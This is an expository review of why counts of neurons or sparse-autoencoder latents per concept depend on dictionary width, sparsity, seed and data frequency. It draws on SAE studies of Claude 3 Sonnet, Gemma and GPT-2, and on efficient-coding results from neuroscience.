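In small networks, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive the random switching-off of units. If they are right, dropout increases the number of neurons per feature and so leaves room for fewer features.

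## How the size and settings of a sparse autoencoder change the count

Bereska and colleagues have good reason to compare only networks analysed in the same way. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and found one latent for San Francisco in the SAE with about 1 million latents. The SAE with 4 million had two latents in its place, and the SAE with 34 million had eleven, each with a narrower meaning. A researcher could therefore report 1, 2 or 11 San Francisco latents, although the model's knowledge of the city was the same in each case.

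Researchers call it feature splitting when a larger dictionary has several narrower latents where a smaller one has a single latent. Some additional latents don't come from splits. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents for earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries, but nothing related to them in the same region of the smallest.

### Why wider dictionaries split concepts

Suppose a model represents whether a text is about San Francisco and whether it is about food, each as a yes/no feature with its own direction. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare two dictionaries that reconstruct such a pair perfectly. One has a latent for each feature, and both are active when a text is about restaurants in San Francisco. The other has three latents, and no two of them are ever active together: San Francisco without food, food without San Francisco,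 and the two combined. The direction of the combined latent is the sum of the other two directions. If $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_{SF}$ are the shares of texts about San Francisco, about food and about both, the average number of active latents is

$$p_S + p_F \;\text{ with two latents,} \qquad p_S + p_F - p_{SF} \;\text{ with three.}$$

If each topic appears in 10% of texts and both appear together in 4%, the average number of active latents per text is 0.20 with two latents and 0.16 with three. SAE training penalises activity, so it favours the three latents whenever the dictionary has room for them. Two of the three respond to San Francisco, compared with one of the original two, so the count for the city doubles.

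The penalty in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet adds up the strength of the activations instead of counting active latents, but the same split also lowers it. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a text about both topics has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 with separate latents. The combined direction has length √2, so the penalty with the combined latent is about 1.41.

Each further property can multiply the count. In Leask's example, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can describe them with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so only one is active. The number of latents for blue rises from one to three because the data contain three shapes.

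Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that SAEs should minimise description length instead, meaning the number of bits it takes to specify the latents' activations. For a yes/no latent that is active with probability *p*, the average is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

In the San Francisco example, the two separate latents need 2 × *H*(0.1) = 0.938 bits. The three exclusive latents need 2 × *H*(0.06) + *H*(0.04) = 0.897 bits, so splitting shortens the description. If the topics were independent, they would appear together in only 1% of texts, and the three latents would need 0.954 bits. Splitting would then make the description longer, although it would still lower the number of active latents. Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. The shortest descriptions came from latents for pen strokes, while sparser SAEs had latents for nearly whole digits.

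A concept may also need several latents because of its position among other concepts. A latent in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one latent can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary can separate all the concept's examples from everything else. If other concepts surround it, several latents can each exclude some of them, and the concept is present where all of these latents are active. In two dimensions, for example, it takes at least three straight lines to enclose a cluster. If examples of other concepts lie among the concept's own, no number of latents can isolate it this way. These results concern which dictionaries are possible, and training may not find them.

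### Absorption

Sometimes a general latent remains but stops firing on cases that it should cover, because a more specific latent covers them instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this feature absorption. Its main example is a latent for words that start with S. When the word "short" appears, a dictionary could activate both this latent and one for "short". If the "short" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, the dictionary can activate that latent alone.

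Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. When one feature occurred only together with a more common one, the latent for the common feature did not activate if the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent had a direction that mixed the two features.

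The researchers then studied spelling in real models, mainly Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies a word's first letter from the model's activations, and looked for the latent most similar to the probe. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). But it didn't fire on "short", which the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" fired instead, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed the part of this latent's direction that lay along the probe's direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect, so it had evidently been supplying the information about the letter S.

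To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained classifiers on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. They counted an additional latent as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one SAE, the letter L had two such latents, one for capitals and one for lower case. To detect absorption, they took words on which all the latents for a letter were silent but the probe was right. They counted a case if one latent had a much larger effect than any other when ablated, and if its direction was at least slightly similar to the probe's. The absorption rate for a letter is then

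$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

All of the several hundred SAEs tested showed absorption. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents. The measured rate is probably too low, because the test misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the general latent still fires weakly.

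The count of latents for "starts with L" may therefore be two or far more. The splitting test gives two, but latents for individual words may also encode the letter. If those count, the total depends on how many common words have their own latents. Absorption also means that when a latent for deception doesn't fire, the model may still be representing deception through a narrower latent.

### Is there a correct dictionary?

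Counting only the latents of the right dictionary would avoid these problems, but Leask found that SAE dictionaries are neither complete nor indivisible. Leask calls a set of units canonical if it has both properties and is also unique. The tests mainly used SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for GPT-2 small, an early language model. They compared latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Leask classed a latent in a larger SAE as novel if its similarity to every latent in a smaller one was below 0.7.

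Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one for "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller SAE generally improved it, but adding the others generally made its reconstructions worse because they duplicated information it already had. Widening an SAE therefore adds missing information and also spreads existing information over more latents. A count of latents for one concept combines both effects.

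Leask broke latents into parts with a second SAE, which represented each of 49,152 decoder directions using about four of its own 2,304 latents but explained only 55% of the variance. These parts are no more canonical than the original dictionary, since the second SAE also has a width and a sparsity setting. Leask concludes that researchers should choose the width that suits their task.

### The same settings with a different seed

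Even with all settings fixed, the latents an SAE learns depend on the random seed that determines its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of the two SAEs so that the directions matched as well as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner. Only 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model.

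Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents found in just one of them. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight, and some of these had clear meanings. The overlap between SAEs fell as the dictionary got wider and as more latents were allowed to be active at once, and it rose with longer training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used 96 seeds to measure how reliably each latent recurs. Their main SAEs were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for one layer of GPT-2. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations, here 64, and sets the rest to zero. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than the 42% Paulo and Belrose reported, but the model and SAE width were different, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared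 only decoder directions.

They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The proportions depended heavily on the type of SAE and on how many latents were active:

| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with activity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
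| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| TopK trained for several sparsity levels at once | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |

Stability is therefore not a measure of quality. The most stable SAE in the table reconstructs the activations worst. Allowing fewer active latents also makes the latents more stable, but Chanin and colleagues found that doing so increases absorption. A latent can appear under every seed and still fail to activate on the same examples of its concept each time.

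Stable latents seem to matter more than unstable ones. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few latents were stable, so the stable latents in the trained model probably reflect something it learned.

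Unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space under each seed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many sets of directions can describe that part about equally well, and that the seed determines which set the SAE finds. They tested this with artificial data containing 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for those 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, while latents for the other 80 recurred almost every time. For concepts like these 20, the number of dimensions can be reproducible even if the latents are not. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that good performance does not guarantee the same latents.

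As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most reliably. After brief further training, the resulting SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, had far fewer unstable latents, and performed competitively on a standard set of tests for SAEs. Pooling makes a list of latents less dependent on the seed, but a pooled latent can still be the product of a split.

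### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the strongest defence of a fixed set of units. It argues that a model can have definite atomic features even if SAEs of different sizes find different features, because each SAE recovers only some of them. The theory makes the usual assumption that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, with at most *K* features active on any input. It also requires that no small group of directions be redundant, so that the activation vector determines which features are active.

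Under these assumptions, and if the inputs cover enough combinations of features, Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary is as efficient. Any dictionary that describes the model exactly with fewer latents must use at least 2*K* of them on some inputs. They compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word for the absence of a sidewalk, so separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are better.

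Real SAEs have fewer latents than there are atomic features, and they only approximate the activations. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle: as a dictionary grows, it recovers more and more of the atomic features, starting with the most common. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature *i* is active, and the features are numbered from most to least common, a dictionary with *m* latents recovers the feature whenever

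$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

Here *M* is the total number of features, *C* is a constant, and the sum is the combined frequency of all features outside the *m* most frequent. The dictionary must also allow the right number of active latents and have an error reasonably close to the lowest possible. This guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only 10 times as many features. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

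Peng and colleagues tested the principle's predictions on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector.

If small dictionaries recover real atomic features, their latents should reappear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues matched latents by direction and found that 72.6% of the latents in one model's 4,096-latent SAEs, and 69.4% in the other's, had a match in every larger SAE. Matching by activations instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. SAEs trained on different collections of text should also share latents for features common to both collections. Between 26% and 59% of latents were shared, compared with at most 15% of directions from principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much variance they explain.

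The theory also predicts that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. Suppose a model has atomic features for "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent to spend on them, an SAE would learn a mixture that fires for all pets. With two, it would learn "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent would cover pets in general. With three, it could learn all the atomic features separately. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in the latents for words that start with "a". The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which a latent fired:

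| Width of SAE | Latent | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 512 | a- | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | a- and ah- | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | ab- | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | ap- | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | as- | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| 131,072 | a- | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| 131,072 | ah- | 87% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | ab- | 0% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 131,072 | ap- | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
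| 131,072 | as- | 3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

The table lists 1, 4 and 5 latents that respond to words starting with "a" at the three widths, but only 1, 0 and 1 of these cover nearly all such words. On average, the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents were the best at recovering both general and specific categories of cities and biological species.

The number of latents allowed to be active matters as well as width. The smaller SAEs allowed 32 active latents per text and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared at intermediate widths. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. This would also explain why the latents for Alcatraz, the Presidio and other places near San Francisco have similar directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, since each would contain the same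 San Francisco feature. A weaker activity penalty should then give one latent for the city and separate ones for what distinguishes each place. Peng and colleagues did not test this on Claude.

These results make it less likely that splitting and seed dependence rule out a fixed set of features. But about 30% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs did not persist, and those that did may still be mixtures that happen to be useful at every width. The proof of a unique dictionary also excludes the hardest case by assumption. It doesn't apply to features like the 20 that lay in one plane in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. It is also unknown whether the results hold for the inner layers of language models, which process text token by token.

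Even if the theory is right, it doesn't support inferences from a large count. In a complete dictionary, each atomic feature would have exactly one latent, however often the model used it. Several latents for one feature would suggest that the dictionary was too narrow or allowed too few active latents. Whether a feature had a latent at all would still be informative.

### Matching latents by energy

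If one latent corresponds to eleven in another dictionary, a one-to-one comparison will miss most of the relationship. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, avoid this by comparing how much activity latents account for. They scale all decoder directions to length 1 and give latent *j*, with activation $h_j$, a weight equal to its share of the total activation energy:

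$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}{\sum_l \mathbb{E}[h_l^2]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the test text. The method then distributes the weight of each latent in one SAE among the latents of the other. Moving weight between two latents costs more the less they fire together. If $e_j$ is the average energy of latent *j*, the similarity $s_{jk}$ of two activation patterns and the cost $c_{jk}$ are

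$$s_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{e_j e_k}}, \qquad c_{jk} = 2 - 2s_{jk}$$

The cost of moving weight between two latents is 0 if their activations are always proportional and 2 if they never fire together. An algorithm looks for the way to move all the weight at the lowest total cost, with a small adjustment that keeps the solution stable. That total measures how different the dictionaries are.

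In the simplest case, a latent splits into three that never fire together and account for 50%, 30% and 20% of its energy. The method assigns these shares to the three latents, so the total is 100% however many pieces there are. A rule that requires a similarity of 0.7 would recognise only the largest piece, because $s_{jk}$ equals the square root of each piece's share of the energy, which gives similarities of about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. Absorption also appears as a fraction. If the word "short" accounted for 5% of the energy of "starts with S", an idealised comparison would assign 95% to the general latent and 5% to the one for "short".

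In an experiment on a tiny language model trained on children's stories, two SAEs with different seeds each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". The method assigned 98.75% of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's energy. The second latent was broader and contained almost all of the first. A simple count would give one latent in each SAE and not show this difference.

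Suvorikova and colleagues also compared SAEs trained with different seeds in three larger models. The weakest latents, which together had 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the difference between dictionaries, while the strongest latents, with half of the energy, accounted for 16–29%. This fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that the latents that vary most between seeds tend to be rarely active. However, the method's weights depend on the text used for the comparison, so a concept that appears often in that text gets more energy. Each experiment also compared SAEs of the same width, so the method has not yet been tried on a real case like the San Francisco latents.

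### Which counts survive

The number of San Francisco latents changes much less across the three SAEs when it is divided by the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents. San Francisco therefore had 0.97, 0.73 and 0.94 latents per million live ones. These are small counts for a single concept, so they can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a concept's share of the live latents is more comparable across widths than its total number of latents.

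The number of latents active at once can also stay roughly constant when the width changes. In Leask's SAEs for GPT-2, the average stayed between 35 and 44 per token as the dictionary grew 128-fold. However, this figure includes the latents for all concepts and depends on the activity penalty the researcher chose.

The count most likely to hold for a new seed includes only latents that recur in most of several SAEs. It is less clear whether the total for a single concept varies much between seeds, because these studies tracked individual latents. For example, San Francisco could have three latents under every seed, even if the three were different each time.

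Sparsity is the hardest setting to correct for, because nobody knows how many features are active in a piece of text. Peng and colleagues point out a pattern that may help, which is that latents have more similar directions when the SAE allows too few of them to be active. Among latents for word beginnings in their SAEs for gemini-embedding-2, the typical similarity was 0.144 in the SAE with about 32,000 latents and 0.008 in the one with 131,000, which also allowed twice as many active latents. If the San Francisco latents in another SAE have very similar directions, their number probably reflects the SAE's settings more than the model.

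## How frequency and variety in the data affect the number of units

Even within one SAE, some concepts have many more latents than others, possibly because they are more common in the data. Neurons in brains and image classifiers are distributed just as unevenly. Of the four inferences people draw from a large count, the best supported is that the concept was common in the training data. Neuroscientists have mathematically derived a link between frequency and the number of units, and experimenters have changed the training data of artificial networks and seen the units change with it.

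### Efficient coding

According to the efficient coding hypothesis, early sensory systems evolved to convey as much information about the world as their limited resources allow. The standard example is the orientation of edges. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex fire most for edges at one angle. A neuron's tuning curve gives its average firing rate at each angle. In photographs, vertical and horizontal edges are more common than diagonal ones, so it might be more efficient to have more neurons for them.

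In *Implicit encoding of prior probabilities in optimal neural populations*, Ganguli and Simoncelli (2010) worked out how many more neurons should prefer common values than rare ones. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of each value *s*, such as an angle. There are *N* neurons, which together fire *R* spikes per second on average. The density $d(s)$ is the number of neurons per degree that prefer angles near *s*, and the gain $g(s)$ is their highest firing rate. Ganguli and Simoncelli assume that neighbouring tuning curves overlap to the same extent everywhere, so where the neurons are twice as dense, their curves are half as wide.

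They measure accuracy by Fisher information, which is high where a small change in *s* changes the neurons' firing a lot compared with its random variation. Here it is approximately proportional to $d(s)^2 g(s)$. The density is squared because halving the width of a curve doubles its slope, and Fisher information depends on the square of the slope. To convey as much information as possible, the neurons should maximise

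$$\int p(s)\,\log\left(d(s)^2\, g(s)\right) ds$$

while the densities add up to *N* and the average firing rate stays at *R*. At the optimum, moving a neuron from one angle to another brings no benefit, which means that the marginal value of density, $2p(s)/d(s)$, is the same at every angle. The density must therefore be proportional to the probability. The same reasoning makes the gain constant, as Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, show in full:

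$$d(s) = N\,p(s), \qquad g(s) = R$$

The result also predicts discrimination thresholds, the smallest differences an animal can reliably detect. The best achievable threshold is proportional to one over the square root of the Fisher information, and so to $1/p(s)$. If near-vertical edges are twice as common as diagonal ones, twice as many neurons should prefer them, with curves half as wide, and the animal should detect differences half as large.

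Whether frequency affects a unit count depends on how the researcher counts. Twice as many neurons prefer angles near the vertical, but each responds to a range half as wide, so an exactly vertical edge activates about as many neurons as a diagonal one. Frequency would therefore affect a count of neurons by preferred angle, but not a count of all neurons that respond to a given edge. Most counts for concepts such as French are of the second kind.

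The link also depends on what the neurons are optimal for. If they minimise the average squared threshold instead of maximising information, their density should be proportional to the square root of the probability. A value 100 times as common as another would then have 10 times as many neurons instead of 100 times, and its threshold would be about a third as large instead of a hundredth.

Ganguli and Simoncelli compared both versions with published data. They took the frequencies of orientations from three collections of photographs, the preferred orientations of 79 macaque neurons, and the discrimination thresholds of four people. With the version that maximises information, the distributions inferred from the neurons and from the thresholds both roughly matched the distribution of orientations in the photographs. The alternative exaggerated the excess of vertical and horizontal edges.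 The results were similar for spatial frequency (how fine a pattern of stripes is), with data from 317 neurons. These comparisons test only the shapes of the distributions, because *N* and *R* are unknown. They also combine neurons from monkeys with thresholds from people.

Later evidence mostly supports these predictions. *Neural and perceptual signatures of efficient sensory coding* (2016) reports good support for the predicted densities and widths across all the sensory attributes it examines. Recordings from single neurons in macaques had given conflicting results on whether preferred orientations are unevenly distributed. In *Orientation anisotropies in macaque visual areas*, Fang, Cai and Lu (2022) found significant unevenness in a large set of images of cortical activity, in the primary visual cortex and in a later area.

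The theory has limits that matter for concepts. It treats one variable at a time. Ganguli and Simoncelli consider the theory reasonable for early stages of sensory processing but unlikely to explain the specialised later stages that produce actions. The exact proportionality can also fail. *Optimal decoding of dynamic stimuli encoded by heterogeneous populations of spiking neurons* (2019) finds that when an animal encounters only a narrow range of values, the best distribution of neurons is shifted relative to the distribution of values.

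### Networks trained on tilted photographs

In animals, something other than experience could explain why more neurons respond to common edges than to rare ones. For instance, animals raised in complete darkness can have an even larger excess of neurons for vertical and horizontal edges. In an artificial network, researchers can change the data and keep everything else the same.

Henderson and Serences (2021), in *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, trained four VGG-16 image classifiers on each of three versions of the same 1.3 million photographs. One version was upright, and the others were rotated counterclockwise by 22.5° and 45°. A round mask hid the photographs' straight borders, which would have added edges of their own. Henderson and Serences then showed the networks images filtered to contain a single orientation,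 which varied between images in one-degree steps.

Each network was best at distinguishing orientations near those most common in its own training set. It also had a disproportionate number of units that preferred these orientations, and many of these units had narrow tuning curves. In a VGG-16 that others had trained on ordinary photographs, the excess was clear in middle and deep layers. Networks with random weights did not have it. This is direct evidence that frequency in the training data affects the number of units. However, the counts leave out about 30% of units because their responses did not fit a bell-shaped curve.

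However, although the units in the deep layers of the network trained on ordinary photographs clustered at vertical and horizontal, sensitivity, measured by Fisher information, peaked about 5° to either side of these orientations and dipped at the orientations themselves. A tuning curve is flat at its peak, so a unit that prefers vertical edges hardly changes its response when a vertical edge tilts by one degree. Its response changes most on the slopes of the curve. Ganguli and Simoncelli's theory does not predict this dip because it assumes that the tuning curves are spread smoothly enough for the slopes of some to cover the peaks of others.

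Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found that architecture contributes too. They measured how much a layer's activations changed when the orientation of a striped pattern changed slightly. Three kinds of network trained on ordinary photographs were most sensitive near vertical and horizontal. After training on photographs rotated by 45°, networks became more sensitive to diagonals but kept some extra sensitivity to vertical and horizontal. Benjamin and colleagues traced part of this extra sensitivity to a common operation that pools information from overlapping squares on a rectangular grid.

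They therefore repeated the test with hue, which such a grid should not affect. A network's sensitivity to each hue roughly followed how often the hue appeared in its training images. When they shifted all hues in the training set by 90° around the colour wheel, the network's sensitivity shifted to match. These experiments measured a layer's overall sensitivity, which a few units with steep responses can raise as much as many units with shallow ones. The results support a link between frequency and how well a network represents something, but only Henderson and Serences counted units.

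### A shortage of neurons or a shortage of training

According to efficient coding, common values should get more neurons because neurons are limited. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because the networks they tested have internal layers with more units than the input has pixels. They propose instead that networks learn common things sooner.

Benjamin and colleagues' clearest example is a linear network that learns to reproduce small patches of photographs and has enough capacity to copy every patch perfectly. Gradient descent trains the network by changing its weights in small steps that reduce the error. They break the patches down into independent patterns of light and dark, some of which vary much more from patch to patch than others. The network's response to each pattern grows at a rate proportional to the pattern's standard deviation in the data. The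 network therefore becomes sensitive to the most variable patterns first, and would become equally sensitive to all of them only after unlimited training.

Common features could also be more useful for the task, so Benjamin and colleagues separated frequency from usefulness. They trained a small network to report the orientation of striped patterns and made some orientations more common. They also deleted some of the correct answers for the common orientations, so that the training set contained the same total amount of information about each orientation. The network still became more sensitive to the common ones. But it did not learn features that provided no information about the answer, however common they were.

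If a common concept gets more units because units are scarce, it should keep that advantage however long training lasts. If it gets more because it is learned faster, the advantage should shrink with further training, so the same data could lead to different counts at different checkpoints. Both effects may operate together. The mathematics of Benjamin and colleagues applies strictly only to linear networks.

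### Which concepts have a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

For language models, the best evidence concerns whether a concept has any latent at all. Templeton and colleagues examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings. To look for a latent, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that named the concept and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. The researchers estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This method overcounts a name such as "lead", which has other meanings.

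Concepts that were mentioned often almost always had a latent, and rare ones usually did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. This frequency was slightly below one mention per million tokens for the smallest SAE and one per 12 million for the largest. When Templeton and colleagues expressed the frequencies relative to the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of having a latent were nearly the same for all three SAEs. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live latents to find one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

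A concept's frequency can therefore be estimated from which SAEs have a latent for it. If a concept has no latent in the middle SAE but has one in the largest, its frequency is probably between about one in 2.7 million and one in 12 million tokens. The odds of having a latent rise gradually around each threshold, so the estimate will be wrong for some concepts.

The same method provides little evidence about a model's abilities. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest SAE. The model may represent the others by combining latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together would identify New York City.

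It is also unclear whether the threshold reflects the model's training data or the SAE's. Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's training data, so concepts that were rare in one were also rare in the other. The SAE's data alone could therefore produce the threshold. The recovery principle of Peng and colleagues implies that an SAE with too few latents favours the concepts that appear most often in its training data, even if the model represents rarer ones equally well. Training another SAE for the same model on text that mentions London boroughs much more often could test this. If more boroughs then had latents, the ones missing from the first SAE would have been evidence about that SAE's data, not the model's.

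### Why varied concepts take more latents

The coverage study explains why a concept has one latent instead of none, but not why some have many. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer an explanation that involves variety as well as frequency. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that the features don't interfere with each other, which rules out feature absorption. If feature *i* is present in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the SAE's loss on it with $n_i$ latents, the average total loss is

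$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

The best SAE divides its *N* latents so that this sum is as small as possible.

Suppose first that every feature is either fully present or absent. Without a latent, the loss on a feature is 1. With one latent, the SAE can reconstruct the feature perfectly, so only the activity penalty remains. More latents don't reduce the loss further, so the best SAE has one latent for each of the *N* most common features. A feature among those *N* therefore has one latent whether it appears in one text in ten or one in ten thousand.

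Many features take a range of values. Hues form a circle, for example, and positions in a line of text form a sequence. Michaud and colleagues call the set of activation vectors for such a feature a feature manifold. They trained SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen. Each latent responded to its own arc of the circle, and the arcs got shorter as the number of latents grew.

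This helps because of the activity penalty. With four latents that point up, down, left and right, a point halfway between two of them needs an activation of about 0.71 from each, a total of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents, a point halfway between two neighbours needs a total of 1.08, and with 24 it needs 1.01. Additional latents keep reducing the penalty, but by less each time.

To see how frequency affects such features, Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on each feature falls as a power of its number of latents, $L_i = n_i^{-\beta}$. A larger $\beta$ means that the first few latents achieve most of the reduction. The quantity to minimise is then $\sum_i p_i n_i^{-\beta}$, with the $n_i$ adding up to *N*. At the optimum, one more latent reduces the loss equally wherever it goes, so

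$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-\beta-1} = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the number of latents a feature gets is proportional to the square root of its frequency. For example, if 110 latents are divided between a feature present in 10% of inputs and one present in 0.1%, the common feature gets 100 and the rare one gets 10, although the common one is 100 times as frequent.

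Other values of $\beta$ lead to very different counts, as this calculation from the formula shows:

| $\beta$ | Latents for a feature 100 times as frequent | Frequency of a feature with 10 times the latents |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 80 times as many | 11 times as high |
| 0.5 | 22 times as many | 32 times as high |
| 1 | 10 times as many | 100 times as high |
| 3 | 3 times as many | 10,000 times as high |

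Anyone who wants to infer frequency from a count would need to know $\beta$, which depends on the shape of the manifold.

Features can also differ in how much variety they contain. Suppose two features are equally frequent, but one has four times the loss of the other at every number of latents. With $\beta = 1$, the one with the higher loss gets twice as many latents. It would also get twice as many if it were equally varied but four times as frequent, so the number of latents alone isn't enough to tell which is the case. San Francisco may have eleven latents in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet because the city is a frequent topic, because texts about it are varied, or both.

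### Whether real SAEs behave this way

Michaud and colleagues worry that one common manifold could take up most of a dictionary when $\beta$ is small. They simulated an SAE with 100 million latents in which the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were yes/no features. The SAE found only about 3 million features, leaving the other 97 million or so latents for the manifold. If a real SAE behaved this way, widening its dictionary would mostly add latents for features it already covered.

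In their model, this problem arises when $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, which measures how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones. The *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and every feature is a manifold with a $\beta$ of 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as wide would increase the number of features with a latent only about fivefold.

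Neither number is known for a real model. SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05. Michaud and colleagues suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7, based on how often latents fire in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. But the firing rates they measured fell as rank to the power of −0.57 and −0.74, and by their definition this power should equal −(1 + $\alpha$). That would make $\alpha$ negative, so these data don't support the worrying case. Michaud and colleagues also mention a more speculative estimate of $\alpha$, between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how language models improve with size.

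The strongest reason for doubt comes from an experiment in which Michaud and colleagues let the feature's strength vary between 0.5 and 2. In the circle experiment, the strength was always the same because every point was equally far from the centre. When it varied, the SAEs stopped adding useful latents at about two per dimension, one for each direction along an axis. A circle would then have about four latents however common it was. The SAEs probably stopped because a latent can no longer pick out an arc by using a threshold. A strong point well away from the latent's direction can activate it more than a weak point exactly on it. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case.

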